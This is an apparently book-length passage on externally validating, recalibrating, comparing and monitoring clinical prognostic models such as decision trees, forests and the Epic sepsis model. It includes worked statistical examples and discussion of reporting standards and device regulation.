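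Recalibration cannot improve a poor ranking of patients by risk, but a hospital with enough data can retrain the model. In *Predicting readmission or death after discharge from the ICU*, De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) describe a boosted-tree tool from Amsterdam that predicted whether patients leaving intensive care would die or return within seven days. Its area under the curve was 0.78 in Amsterdam but 0.72 in Leiden, although the two Dutch university hospitals had patients of similar age and weight. Retraining on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 raised the area to 0.79 in patients from 2018 and 2019. Adding two more years of data made no difference.

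The gain in net benefit was small, from about 0.03 to 0.035 at a threshold of 5%, or about five more true positives per 1,000 patients. Part of it may come from the predictors the Leiden team added, which covered how ill the patients were and which specialty was treating them. The team also had to recalibrate the predicted risks. They used isotonic regression, which replaces the predictions with observed frequencies and never gives a higher prediction a lower risk.

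Retraining a single tree means choosing new cut-offs, with all the risks of the original search. Leiden had 10,052 admissions and 577 deaths or readmissions to work with, more than many hospitals have. A smaller hospital could keep the tree's questions and compare two or three cut-offs already in use elsewhere, or express the original cut-offs as multiples of its laboratory's normal limits. Either change produces a new tree, so the test at the other hospital no longer counts as external validation. Royston and Altman list data-chosen cut-offs among the features that make a model more likely to do badly in such a test, so a second search on a small group may only replace one unstable value with another.

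A hospital should abandon a tree if, among enough local patients, its leaves come out in the wrong order of risk, or if after recalibration it still has no more net benefit than treating everyone or nobody at the thresholds doctors use. The testicular cancer tree met the first condition. A new tree grown on the same characteristics did little better, so doctors would need a new predictor, such as a better blood marker, before growing another made sense.

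## Comparing the tool with established scores and simpler models

A tree that predicts well at a new hospital may not be worth adopting if doctors there already have a score that predicts as well, or if a regression on age and a few routine measurements would predict as well.

### Rules for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, both tools have to predict the same outcome over the same period for the same patients. Figures from separate studies can mislead, as *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of calculators for surgical patients, illustrates. Across eight studies, the American NSQIP calculator had a median area under the curve of 0.83 for death around the time of surgery, ranging from 0.62 to 0.97. NELA, a British score for emergency abdominal surgery, also reached 0.83 in one study, but NSQIP scored 0.80 when that study compared the two directly.

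The comparison should also use patients whose data were not used to build either tool. Researchers often test a new tree on their own hospital's patients and compare it with an older score developed elsewhere. Even if the test patients are new, the tree has an advantage because it was built on data that reflect that hospital's death rate, laboratory methods and treatment habits.

Suppose a tree sorts a hospital's next 1,000 patients into 600 with a 5% risk of death, 300 with a 20% risk and 100 with a 60% risk, and all three risks are correct. An old score from a hospital with sicker patients sorts them into the same groups but doubles the odds of death, giving risks of about 10%, 33% and 75%. At a risk threshold of 8%, the tree flags 400 patients and has a net benefit of 0.096. The old score flags everyone and has a net benefit of 0.076. The tree's advantage seems to be equivalent to 20 more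 true positives per 1,000 patients, but halving the old score's odds would make the two tools' predictions identical. Researchers should therefore recalibrate both tools or neither.

*Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, a study of death within 30 days of hip fracture surgery, acknowledges a similar advantage. Its researchers built and tested their models on one American surgical registry and warn that this is not definitive external validation. They also could not compare their models with the registry's own online calculator, because nobody has published its weights.

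A model can look good because it is compared with a weak one. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* describes a machine learning model for patients with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks and unstable angina. The model used 48 variables from 24,178 patients and had a C-index of 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the established TIMI risk score. A C-index of 0.49 is no better than guessing, so doing better than it proves little. The new model did not do significantly better than an ordinary regression with stepwise selection of predictors.

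Finally, researchers should report the difference between the tools with its own confidence interval. Suppose a tree has a C-index of 0.79 and a score has 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.025. Their separate 95% intervals, 0.74 to 0.84 and 0.70 to 0.80, overlap, which readers may take to mean that there is no real difference. But if both tools are tested on the same patients, an unusually easy sample raises both figures. The variance of the difference is

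s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors and r is the correlation between the two estimates. If r is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.016, and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.07. If the tools had been tested on separate groups of patients, r would be 0 and the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.11. In practice, researchers draw bootstrap samples of the patients, calculate both C-indexes in each sample and record the difference.

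### Twenty-two COVID-19 scores in London

*Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) was the largest comparison of this kind early in the pandemic. Gupta and colleagues used a published review to find every prognostic model for COVID-19 released by 5 May 2020, and added general scores that doctors already used. They could rebuild 22 models, five of which predated the pandemic. They had to leave out others because the developers had not published the weights or because the models needed tests, such as CT scans, that the hospital did not do routinely.

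The test patients were 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital London between February and April 2020. Of these, 115 died and 180 deteriorated, meaning they died or needed more breathing support than ordinary oxygen. Gupta and colleagues used measurements from within 24 hours of arrival and filled in missing values by multiple imputation. They tested each model on an outcome as close as possible to the one it was built to predict. They also tested five single measurements chosen beforehand.

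| Tool | Outcome | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2, the early-warning score in British hospitals | Deterioration within 24 hours | 0.78 (0.73 to 0.83) |
| NEWS2 combined with age and blood tests | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) |
| Oxygen saturation alone | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.81) |
| REMS, an emergency department score | Death in hospital | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.81) |
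| Age alone | Death in hospital | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.81) |
| The Wuhan tree | Death in hospital | 0.58 (0.49 to 0.67) |

REMS uses age together with five other measurements, such as blood pressure and breathing rate, and it ranked patients no better than age alone.

Gupta and colleagues then recalibrated every model and both single measurements to the London patients and compared their net benefit at risk thresholds up to 50%. No model did consistently better than oxygen saturation alone for predicting deterioration or age alone for predicting death. The researchers concluded that hospitals should not adopt any of the 22 models for routine use in COVID-19.

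Only one of the models, the Wuhan tree, was a tree. The study counted it among the thirteen points scores, and nine models were regressions. Missing data may partly explain the tree's poor result, since only 183 of the 411 patients had a measurement of LDH, the enzyme used in its first split. However, the results were similar when the researchers used only patients with complete data.

The comparison was fairer than most but still favoured some tools. The researchers picked age and oxygen saturation as the strongest of the five measurements in the same 411 patients they used for the comparison. This favours those two measurements slightly, although a bootstrap check found almost no optimism. NEWS2 had to predict only the next 24 hours, which is easier than predicting a whole hospital stay. Areas under the curve generally fell as the prediction period lengthened, so NEWS2's lead of 0.02 over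 oxygen saturation is not a like-for-like result.

Some models were also tested on a different outcome from the one they were built to predict. A Chinese regression model predicted odds of deterioration that were about 70 times too high on average. Its developers had counted an oxygen saturation of 93% or less as severe disease. At least half of the London patients had 91% or less on arrival and so would have been severe cases by that definition, but many of them never needed the breathing support that counted as deterioration in London, a mismatch that recalibration could not fix.

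The intervals extend about 0.05 on either side, and all the patients came from one hospital, so the study could have missed a small real advantage for one of the models. Still, it gives developers a useful minimum standard. A new tree should do better than the best single bedside measurement, and developers can check this without new data.

### Forests against the Cox model

If doctors have no established score for a disease, the natural comparison for a forest or boosted model is a Cox model built on the same patients. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues, 2025) covered 196 studies, but only 39 reported C-indexes for overall survival that the reviewers could compare. In these, machine learning did better than the Cox model in every type of cancer except cervical cancer. Random survival forests did better than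 the Cox model in most studies, but generally did worse in breast and cervical cancer.

The size of the advantage varied greatly. One study in the review compared the methods on four large groups of patients.

| Cancer | Patients | Cox model, C-index | Forest, C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 181,249 | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| Breast | 154,401 | 0.791 | 0.801 |
| Lung | 28,927 | 0.707 | 0.694 |
| Colorectal | 11,098 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

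On average, the two methods performed equally well. A different study in the review compared them on ten smaller groups, of between 295 and 539 patients, and the forest scored higher in all ten, by 0.009 to 0.078. The study's own new method scored higher than the forest in the same groups, by 0.056 to 0.207. O'Donnell and colleagues found throughout the review that the method a paper introduced usually performed best, and they suggest that biased study designs and selective publication may be partly responsible. Researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with, and they may not publish a method that performs worse.

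Many of the 196 studies also had faults that tend to favour flexible methods. Eleven tested their models only on the patients used to build them. Nine used the outcomes of all their patients to choose predictors before setting any aside for testing, and another 13 did not make clear whether they had. About a quarter of the studies checked calibration, and only six reported net benefit. The review supports the claim that forests often rank cancer patients slightly better than Cox models, but it provides little evidence on whether the risks forests predict are better.

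Neutral comparisons, by researchers who are not promoting a new method, have found smaller gains. In *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) tuned each method twice, once for the C-index and once for the integrated Brier score, and judged the results on six measures. Some forests and boosted models had better average ranks than the Cox model, but none was significantly better under either tuning. They concluded that the Cox model is sufficient for most people who want predictions from data with few predictors.

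#### Judging calibration as well as ranking

Graf and colleagues' simulated trials, which showed that forests can predict too narrow a range of risks, also show that the choice of measure can change which method does better. They based the simulations on two real trials, one of 312 patients with a liver disease and one of 474 men with advanced prostate cancer. In the prostate trial, the effect of treatment depended on characteristics such as age and whether the cancer had spread to the bones. For each setting, they built models on 500 simulated trials and tested them on new simulated patients. The table shows which method did better in trials of 400 patients when 30% were censored.

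| Trial imitated | Hazard over time | Better C-index | Better integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | Falling or constant | Forest | Forest |
| Liver disease | Rising | Forest | Cox, very slightly |
| Liver disease | Treatment effect changes | Forest | Cox, clearly |
| Prostate cancer | Falling or constant | Forest | Cox, slightly |
| Prostate cancer | Rising | Forest | Forest |
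| Prostate cancer | Treatment effect changes | Forest | Forest |

The forest had the better C-index in every row, but the Cox model had the better integrated Brier score in half of them. The Cox model did even better when 60% of patients were censored. In the prostate setting with 400 patients, it had the better Brier score whenever the treatment effect was constant over time.

In the third row, the Cox model's predicted risks were, surprisingly, closer to the truth than the forest's, even though a treatment effect that changes over time breaks the Cox model's main assumption. When the treatment effect both changed over time and differed between patients, the forest did clearly better, probably because it can find such combinations without the analyst specifying them.

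Two features of the study favoured the Cox model. The simulated survival times came from a Cox-type equation, and the method for drawing the calibration curves relied on Cox regression, which Graf and colleagues say may have influenced the calibration results. The comparison also favoured the forest in one way, because the researchers tried six splitting rules and the table counts a win for the forest if any of them beat the Cox model.

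Results from the two real trials look better for forests. In the liver trial, the standard forest had a C-index of 0.855 and the Cox model 0.776. In the prostate trial, the figures were 0.66 and 0.52, but the forest's interval ran from 0.44 to 0.88. These are .632+ bootstrap estimates, which can still overestimate how well a forest performs.

A team with a few hundred patients and a dozen ordinary predictors should fit a Cox model first, with smooth curves for measurements such as age. It has good reason to prefer a forest if the forest has both a better C-index and a better Brier score on patients not used to build either model. If only the C-index improves, the team should check the forest's calibration before trusting the risks it predicts.

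### POTTER in emergency surgery

POTTER is a calculator that surgeons use on their phones to predict death and complications within 30 days of an emergency operation. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections*, a review of scores for flesh-eating infections, explains that POTTER uses optimal classification trees, the counterpart for yes/no outcomes of the whole-tree methods for survival data. The review describes these trees as more accurate than classical trees and contrasts them with regression models, whose interactions are fixed. Their flexibility is a reason to expect better predictions, but researchers still have to test whether POTTER beats the calculators surgeons already have.

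*The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator* describes a test at a Brazilian academic hospital, intended as the first outside the United States. Researchers enrolled 194 patients between November 2020 and July 2021 and judged that POTTER predicted death and complications well. The group included trauma patients, for whom POTTER was not designed, so this was a harder test than one in the original setting.

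The study is too small to support firm conclusions, because 194 patients cannot include the usual minimum of 100 deaths and 100 survivors. It also aimed to check POTTER in a new country, but a surgeon choosing a calculator needs to know how it compares with the alternatives on the same patients. For emergency abdominal surgery, the obvious alternative is NELA, which had an area under the curve of 0.818 in a comparison where the older P-POSSUM score had 0.769. A study that ran POTTER and NELA on several hundred emergency patients, and recalibrated both, would be more useful than another test of POTTER alone.

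### PRAISE in acute coronary syndrome

PRAISE predicts death, another heart attack and major bleeding in the year after an acute coronary syndrome. Its developers used adaptive boosting, an early form of boosting, with 25 variables. They built the score on 19,826 patients and tested it on 3,444 others. *Stratification of Early Arrhythmic Risk in Patients Admitted for Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that the first group came from two registries and that the second was pooled from a randomized trial and two more registries.

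A later team tested PRAISE on its own patients and found much weaker results. The table gives the C-index, or the area under the curve, for each outcome.

| Outcome within a year | Later test | Developers' test | Predicted events for each one that occurred, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.83) | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 2.3 |
| Heart attack | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.69) | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.85) | 3.8 |
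| Major bleeding | 0.62 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.86 (0.82 to 0.89) | 9.4 |

For bleeding, the interval in the later test includes 0.5, so the score may have been no better than guessing. It also predicted more than nine times as many major bleeds as occurred. A doctor who relied on its predictions might have stopped a useful anticlotting drug too early.

The developers' own results also give reason for caution. For bleeding, the area under the curve rose from 0.70 in patients held back from the two original registries to 0.86 in the pooled group, whereas performance usually falls in new patients. One of the added registries covered frail elderly people, and combining them with people fit enough to enter a trial widens the mix of patients, which may explain part of the rise.

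The later team also found that patients in the high-risk group had 12 times the hazard of death of those in the low-risk group (interval 5 to 28). This ratio compares the two ends of the scale, so it can be that large even when the C-index is 0.75. The team concluded that PRAISE had limited potential without refitting.

Doctors already use GRACE, which guidelines recommend for these patients. In the later test, PRAISE had a slightly higher net benefit than GRACE for one-year death at thresholds between 5% and 10%. GRACE is not a suitable comparison for all three outcomes because, as Hara, O'Leary and colleagues explain in *A comparison of risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndromes*, it does not predict bleeding. PRECISE-DAPT and PARIS do, so a fair test of PRAISE should include at least two established scores.

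*Extension of the GRACE score* (2025) describes a machine learning version of GRACE for patients whose heart tracing does not show the pattern of a complete blockage. Researchers built its one-year model on 400,054 patients from England, Wales and Northern Ireland, as part of a study that covered ten countries. In external validation, the area under the curve was 0.84 for death within a year and 0.90 for death in hospital. PRAISE's original 0.92 for one-year death can't be compared directly with the 0.84 because it comes from different patients. Any new tree for this condition now has to outperform a score that was itself built with machine learning, using data from far more patients.

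### Models pretrained on synthetic patients

Tabular foundation models are a new kind of competitor to trees. They are neural networks that learn to predict from tables of data by training on huge numbers of artificial ones. Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) built one for survival data in *SurvICL*. In each training round, a program generates artificial patients with characteristics and times of death, then censors some of them. The network uses the censored records of one set of patients to predict when others will die. The program has every true time of death, so it can score the predictions directly, and the network learns to allow for censoring.

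After this training, the network's weights stay fixed. To predict a real patient's survival, a hospital gives the network the records of earlier patients and the new patient's characteristics, and it returns a survival curve. Nobody has to grow trees, search for cut-offs or tune settings.

Alberge and colleagues compared SurvICL with 20 other methods, including forests, boosted trees and the Cox model. They used 40 datasets to make their design choices and reported results on 63 others. They compared the methods in pairs on every dataset and calculated the percentage of these comparisons in which each method had the better score.

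| Datasets | Measure | SurvICL | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 | Integrated Brier score | 82.9% | 71.3% (Cox model) |
| All 63 | C-index | 77.7% | 71.6% (random survival forest) |
| 44 with fewer than 1,000 records | Integrated Brier score | 84.9% | 77.2% (Cox model) |

On the small datasets, SurvICL's lead over the Cox model was not statistically significant, and no tree-based method beat the Cox model on the Brier score. On the 19 larger datasets, the boosted-tree program SurvivalBoost came first on the Brier score, winning 86.9% of its pairwise comparisons, although SurvICL still had the best average rank for the C-index. A hospital with many thousands of records therefore still has good reason to use boosting.

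These percentages count wins and do not show how large they were, so a method could win most pairings by margins too small to affect any patient. Some of the datasets are not medical, and cover subjects such as divorce and unemployment. The researchers were testing their own model, which matters given how often new methods win in the papers that introduce them. But they kept the 63 datasets out of the design process, and they let the other methods tune their settings on records that overlapped with later test sets, which if anything helped the competition. (SurvivalBoost is also the work of some of the same people.)

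The comparison did not include single trees or established clinical scores, so it doesn't show whether SurvICL would beat NEWS2 or GRACE. SurvICL would also be harder to share with another hospital than a tree, which fits on a card. Its predictions depend on the patient records it receives, so two hospitals that supply their own records will get different risks for the same patient. Anyone who wants to validate it as a finished tool has to settle on one unchanging set of records first, then test SurvICL with that set on new patients.

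## Reporting, approval and monitoring in use

Doctors deciding whether to use a new prognostic tool usually start with the paper that introduced it. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that such a paper should contain. It replaces the 2015 TRIPOD guideline, which dealt mainly with regression. Six of the items matter most for trees.

| What the paper should report | Why it matters for a tree |
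|---|---|
| Every predictor considered at the start, and any selection before modelling | The number searched, not the number kept, determines how much data the tree needs |
| How the researchers decided on the number of patients | A tree usually needs more than a regression model |
| How each measurement entered the analysis | Readers can see whether the cut-offs came from earlier studies or from a search |
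| Every step of model building, including the choice of settings | Internal validation has to repeat all of these steps |
| How the researchers chose any risk groups or thresholds | They may have picked the ones that looked best |
| The full model, as a formula, code or program | Another hospital can't test a tree whose leaves say only "high risk" |

A paper can satisfy every item on a reporting checklist and still describe a bad study. For example, researchers who write that they chose the cut-off with the lowest P-value in all their patients have reported their method properly, but that doesn't make the cut-off any more reliable.

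### Judging an invented paper

Readers can judge the study itself with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

Suppose a hospital publishes a tree that predicts death within 30 days of admission with pneumonia. The researchers had 400 patients, of whom 60 died, and 25 candidate blood tests. They searched all 400 patients for the best cut-off on each test and kept the five tests with the lowest P-values. They then set aside a random 120 patients, grew the tree on the other 280, and reported an area under the curve of 0.88 in the 120. They justified the size of the study by dividing 60 deaths by five predictors to get 12 deaths per predictor.

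| Question, in brief | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Development: was the sample size reasonable? | No | There were 2.4 deaths for each of the 25 candidates |
| Development: did the researchers handle continuous predictors appropriately? | No | They split each test at a data-chosen cut-off |
| Evaluation: did they avoid relying on apparent performance alone? | Yes | They held back 120 patients |
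| Evaluation: was the sample size reasonable? | No | The 120 patients included about 18 deaths |
| Evaluation: did they avoid data leakage? | No | The test patients helped to choose the cut-offs and the predictors |
| Evaluation: did they measure performance appropriately? | No | They reported neither calibration nor net benefit |

With 15% of patients dying and the customary assumption about R², the sample size formula for regression requires about 2,500 patients for 25 parameters. The study's 400 patients would support only four. Its test group had 18 deaths, whereas a validation study usually needs 100.

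Moons and colleagues separate the two sets of questions because researchers develop a model once but can evaluate it many times. If another hospital tested the pneumonia tree, unchanged, on 2,000 of its own patients, that evaluation could have a low risk of bias, and the tree might even perform well, although its development was poor.

### What reviewers find

Lei, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, applied the questions to 84 studies of sepsis, a response to infection in which the organs begin to fail. They judged 64 studies (76%) to be at high risk of bias in developing the model, and 50 of the 76 that evaluated a model (66%) to be at high risk of bias in the evaluation. Only 18 studies included external validation, 46 examined calibration and 26 reported decision curves. In 36 studies the main data came from versions of one American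 intensive care database, MIMIC, which means that many of the 235 models were trained on overlapping groups of patients.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, reviewed nine studies of patients with sepsis and kidney injury, all of which used forests and boosted trees. They rated all nine at high risk of bias in the results section, but gave the number as eight in the discussion. Most studies did not make clear whether they had chosen predictors using only the training patients. One forest had an area under the curve of 0.99 in training and 0.80 in internal validation. For another, it fell from 0.88 in training to 0.64 in external validation.

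By contrast, Yimer, Belsti and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, found a generally low risk of bias in 20 models for women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. However, only one study had justified its sample size and only one model had been externally validated. One model was a decision tree built from about 1,100 candidate substances in the blood, in a study where 55 women developed diabetes. The review reports 7.9 events per predictor for it, which is 55 divided by the seven predictors in the finished tree, but dividing by all the candidates gives about 0.05.

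The reviewers' own rules explain part of the disagreement. Lei and colleagues rated a whole domain as high risk if the answer to any question was "no", whereas Moons and colleagues say that a "no" should not automatically lead to that rating. Old papers are also hard to rate because many leave out details that nobody asked for at the time. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the 2019 version of the tool for this reason, as the new one was expected to record mostly missing information rather than proven bias. The answers to the separate questions are therefore more useful than the overall rating.

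### When a tool is a medical device

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, but Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. To be exempt under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must work with medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must advise health professionals, not patients. The professionals must also be able to review the basis of its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. A tree that shows its four questions beside the result is more likely to meet this last condition than a boosted model with 3,000 trees.

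The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance. In 2022 it took the view that software usually falls outside the exemption if it gives the probability of a specific disease or supports urgent decisions. It relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026, so developers need to check the current version.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software intended for medical prediction or prognosis is a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess devices in class IIa or above before the manufacturer can sell them. Hospitals that make a tool for their own use can avoid many of the regulation's requirements if they meet certain conditions, including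 that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for any AI system that is a medical device and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Software that applies a tree grown from data probably counts as an AI system, while software that only applies rules written entirely by people does not. The manufacturer must manage risks, use representative data, keep technical documentation, state the system's accuracy, allow for human oversight and monitor the product after sale. The hospital must assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

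Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the amended text before relying on the 2027 date.

Both systems allow planned updates. An American manufacturer can include in its application a plan for future changes, and changes that follow an authorised plan need no new application. Under the AI Act, a change needs no new assessment if the manufacturer specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

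### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, along with a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of developing sepsis. The first version, released in 2018, was a regression model. The second, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, and each hospital trains it on its own records.

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.73 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, using data from three health systems. Later independent tests cited in *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) found 0.60 to 0.64. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* examined independent tests of several Epic tools and found that performance was lower and more variable than Epic had reported. TechTarget, a trade publication, gives the review's average for the sepsis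 model as 0.65. None of the tools, including an index meant to identify patients who need end-of-life care, averaged more than 0.79.

The first version's apparent accuracy also depended on when its predictions were made. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 adults in hospital. The model appeared accurate if the test included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then their doctors already suspected it. One of the model's predictors was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, so the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicion.

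Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the boosted trees on 227,091 hospital visits. They left out predictions made after a patient met the definition of sepsis. To compare the four health systems, they found the cut-off score in each that identified 60% of the cases. The last column is calculated from their figures.

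| Health system | Area under the curve | Score that finds 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Patients flagged per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | about 190 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | about 150 |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | about 80 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | about 50 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from trees, because Epic had also changed the predictors and added local training. Michigan could not safely copy Emory's cut-off score of 37, because that cut-off would find fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

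The high figures at Emory and MetroHealth are probably partly due to the mix of patients, since half the visits there lasted about five hours or less. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how large this effect can be. They ran the boosted trees on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing doctors the scores. The area under the curve was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to give a low score.

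The area under the curve also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 with the definition used for American hospital quality reports and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. With the definition used to train the model, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they often do when they suspect sepsis. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and a hospital cannot compare the score directly with a risk threshold.

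### Drift and alert rates

A tool that works when a hospital adopts it can get worse as the hospital changes. Statisticians call this drift. The patients may change, for example if the hospital opens a cancer ward. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients. The laboratory may also switch methods, or better treatment may lower the risk in every leaf of the tree.

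A hospital using a tree to predict death within a year must wait up to a year to learn each patient's outcome, but it can immediately count how many patients fall into each leaf. If it admits 400 patients a month and 10% usually fall into the highest-risk leaf, it should expect about 40 there each month, typically varying by about six through chance. If 65 patients fall into that leaf one month, staff should check for a new laboratory method or a change in admissions before anyone acts on the predictions.

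Once outcomes are known, the hospital should compare the number of deaths with the number predicted, as well as recalculating the area under the curve. Dutta and colleagues checked for drift every week for less than six months and found none, but they tracked only how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without, which does not reveal poor calibration.

Alert rates also need monitoring, because doctors may start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often. The sepsis model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues found that only one in 24 to one in 69 scores above the chosen level was followed by sepsis within four hours. They suggest temporarily suppressing further alerts for the same patient, and tested an eight-hour period.

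The hospital should decide in advance which findings will lead to an update, who will approve it and how to test it. Recalibration is usually the first step. Before switching, the hospital can run the new version in the background on current patients. Afterwards it can keep the old version running in the background, as the four health systems did with Epic's first version, so that staff can go back to it if the new one does worse.

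### When a prediction changes the outcome

Once doctors act on a tool's predictions, the outcomes are no longer those it was built to predict. Suppose a tree flags 200 of 1,000 patients. With usual care, 40% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would die.

| What doctors do for flagged patients | Deaths among the 200 flagged | Deaths among the other 800 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
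| Usual care | 80 | 40 | 0.77 |
| Extra treatment that halves the risk | 40 | 40 | 0.66 |
| Less treatment, because they expect death | 160 | 40 | 0.88 |

In the second row, using the tree has saved 40 lives, but its predictions look worse than before because it predicted a risk of 40% for the flagged patients and only 20% died. If the hospital recalibrated the tree on these patients, the same leaf would have a risk of 20%. Doctors who act at a risk threshold of 25% would then stop giving the extra treatment, and 80 of the next 200 such patients would die.

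The third row shows a more dangerous case because nothing looks wrong. Suppose the tree had wrongly predicted a risk of 80% for the flagged patients. If doctors believed it and limited treatment, 80% of these patients might die, and the tree would appear perfectly calibrated. It also has the highest area under the curve in the table. Because predictions can be self-fulfilling in this way, the study of neurological intensive care warned that doctors might give up on patients too early.

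Both effects could have occurred with the sepsis model, because doctors were receiving alerts from the new version while Wong and colleagues collected their data. An early antibiotic might prevent a case of sepsis and make a correct alert look false. But the study's definition of sepsis required a laboratory culture and antibiotics as well as failing organs, so an alert that led doctors to order a culture and antibiotics could also turn a borderline patient into a confirmed case. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, which suggests that neither effect was large, although they could have cancelled each other out.

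Before adopting the tool, a hospital can avoid the problem by running it without showing doctors its predictions, as Mass General Brigham did. Once the tool is in use, the hospital should at least record which flagged patients received extra treatment and which had treatment withdrawn. The most reliable check is to show doctors the predictions for a random selection of patients and not for the others. If the tool may already be helping, the hospital can instead introduce it one ward at a time, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those that do not have it yet.

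### Testing again at every hospital

Youssef and colleagues argue that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the main test of a model. They say a good result in one place shows only that the model worked for those patients in that period. Many models also use information about how a hospital delivers care, such as which tests its doctors order, and this varies between hospitals. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmission equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own records, run it without using its predictions in care, adjust it if necessary and keep testing it for as long as doctors use it.

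Even after local training, the score at which the boosted sepsis model found 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. Each hospital needed its own data to choose a score, because even careful earlier tests at other hospitals could not have shown which one to use.

The proposal's main weakness is that it would replace external validation instead of adding to it. A hospital choosing between two tools needs evidence before it spends money and staff time on installing either, and at that point the only evidence comes from studies done elsewhere. Independent studies also showed every hospital using Epic's first version that it was weak. Repeated tests also produce false alarms. If a hospital checks a stable model every month and reacts to any P-value below 0.05, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

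Small hospitals would gain least from relying on their own tests of a prognostic tool. A hospital where 30 patients a year die of the disease in question would need more than three years to record 100 deaths, and by then laboratory methods and treatments may have changed. Small hospitals can pool their results if they all use the same unchanged tool and report each hospital's figures separately.
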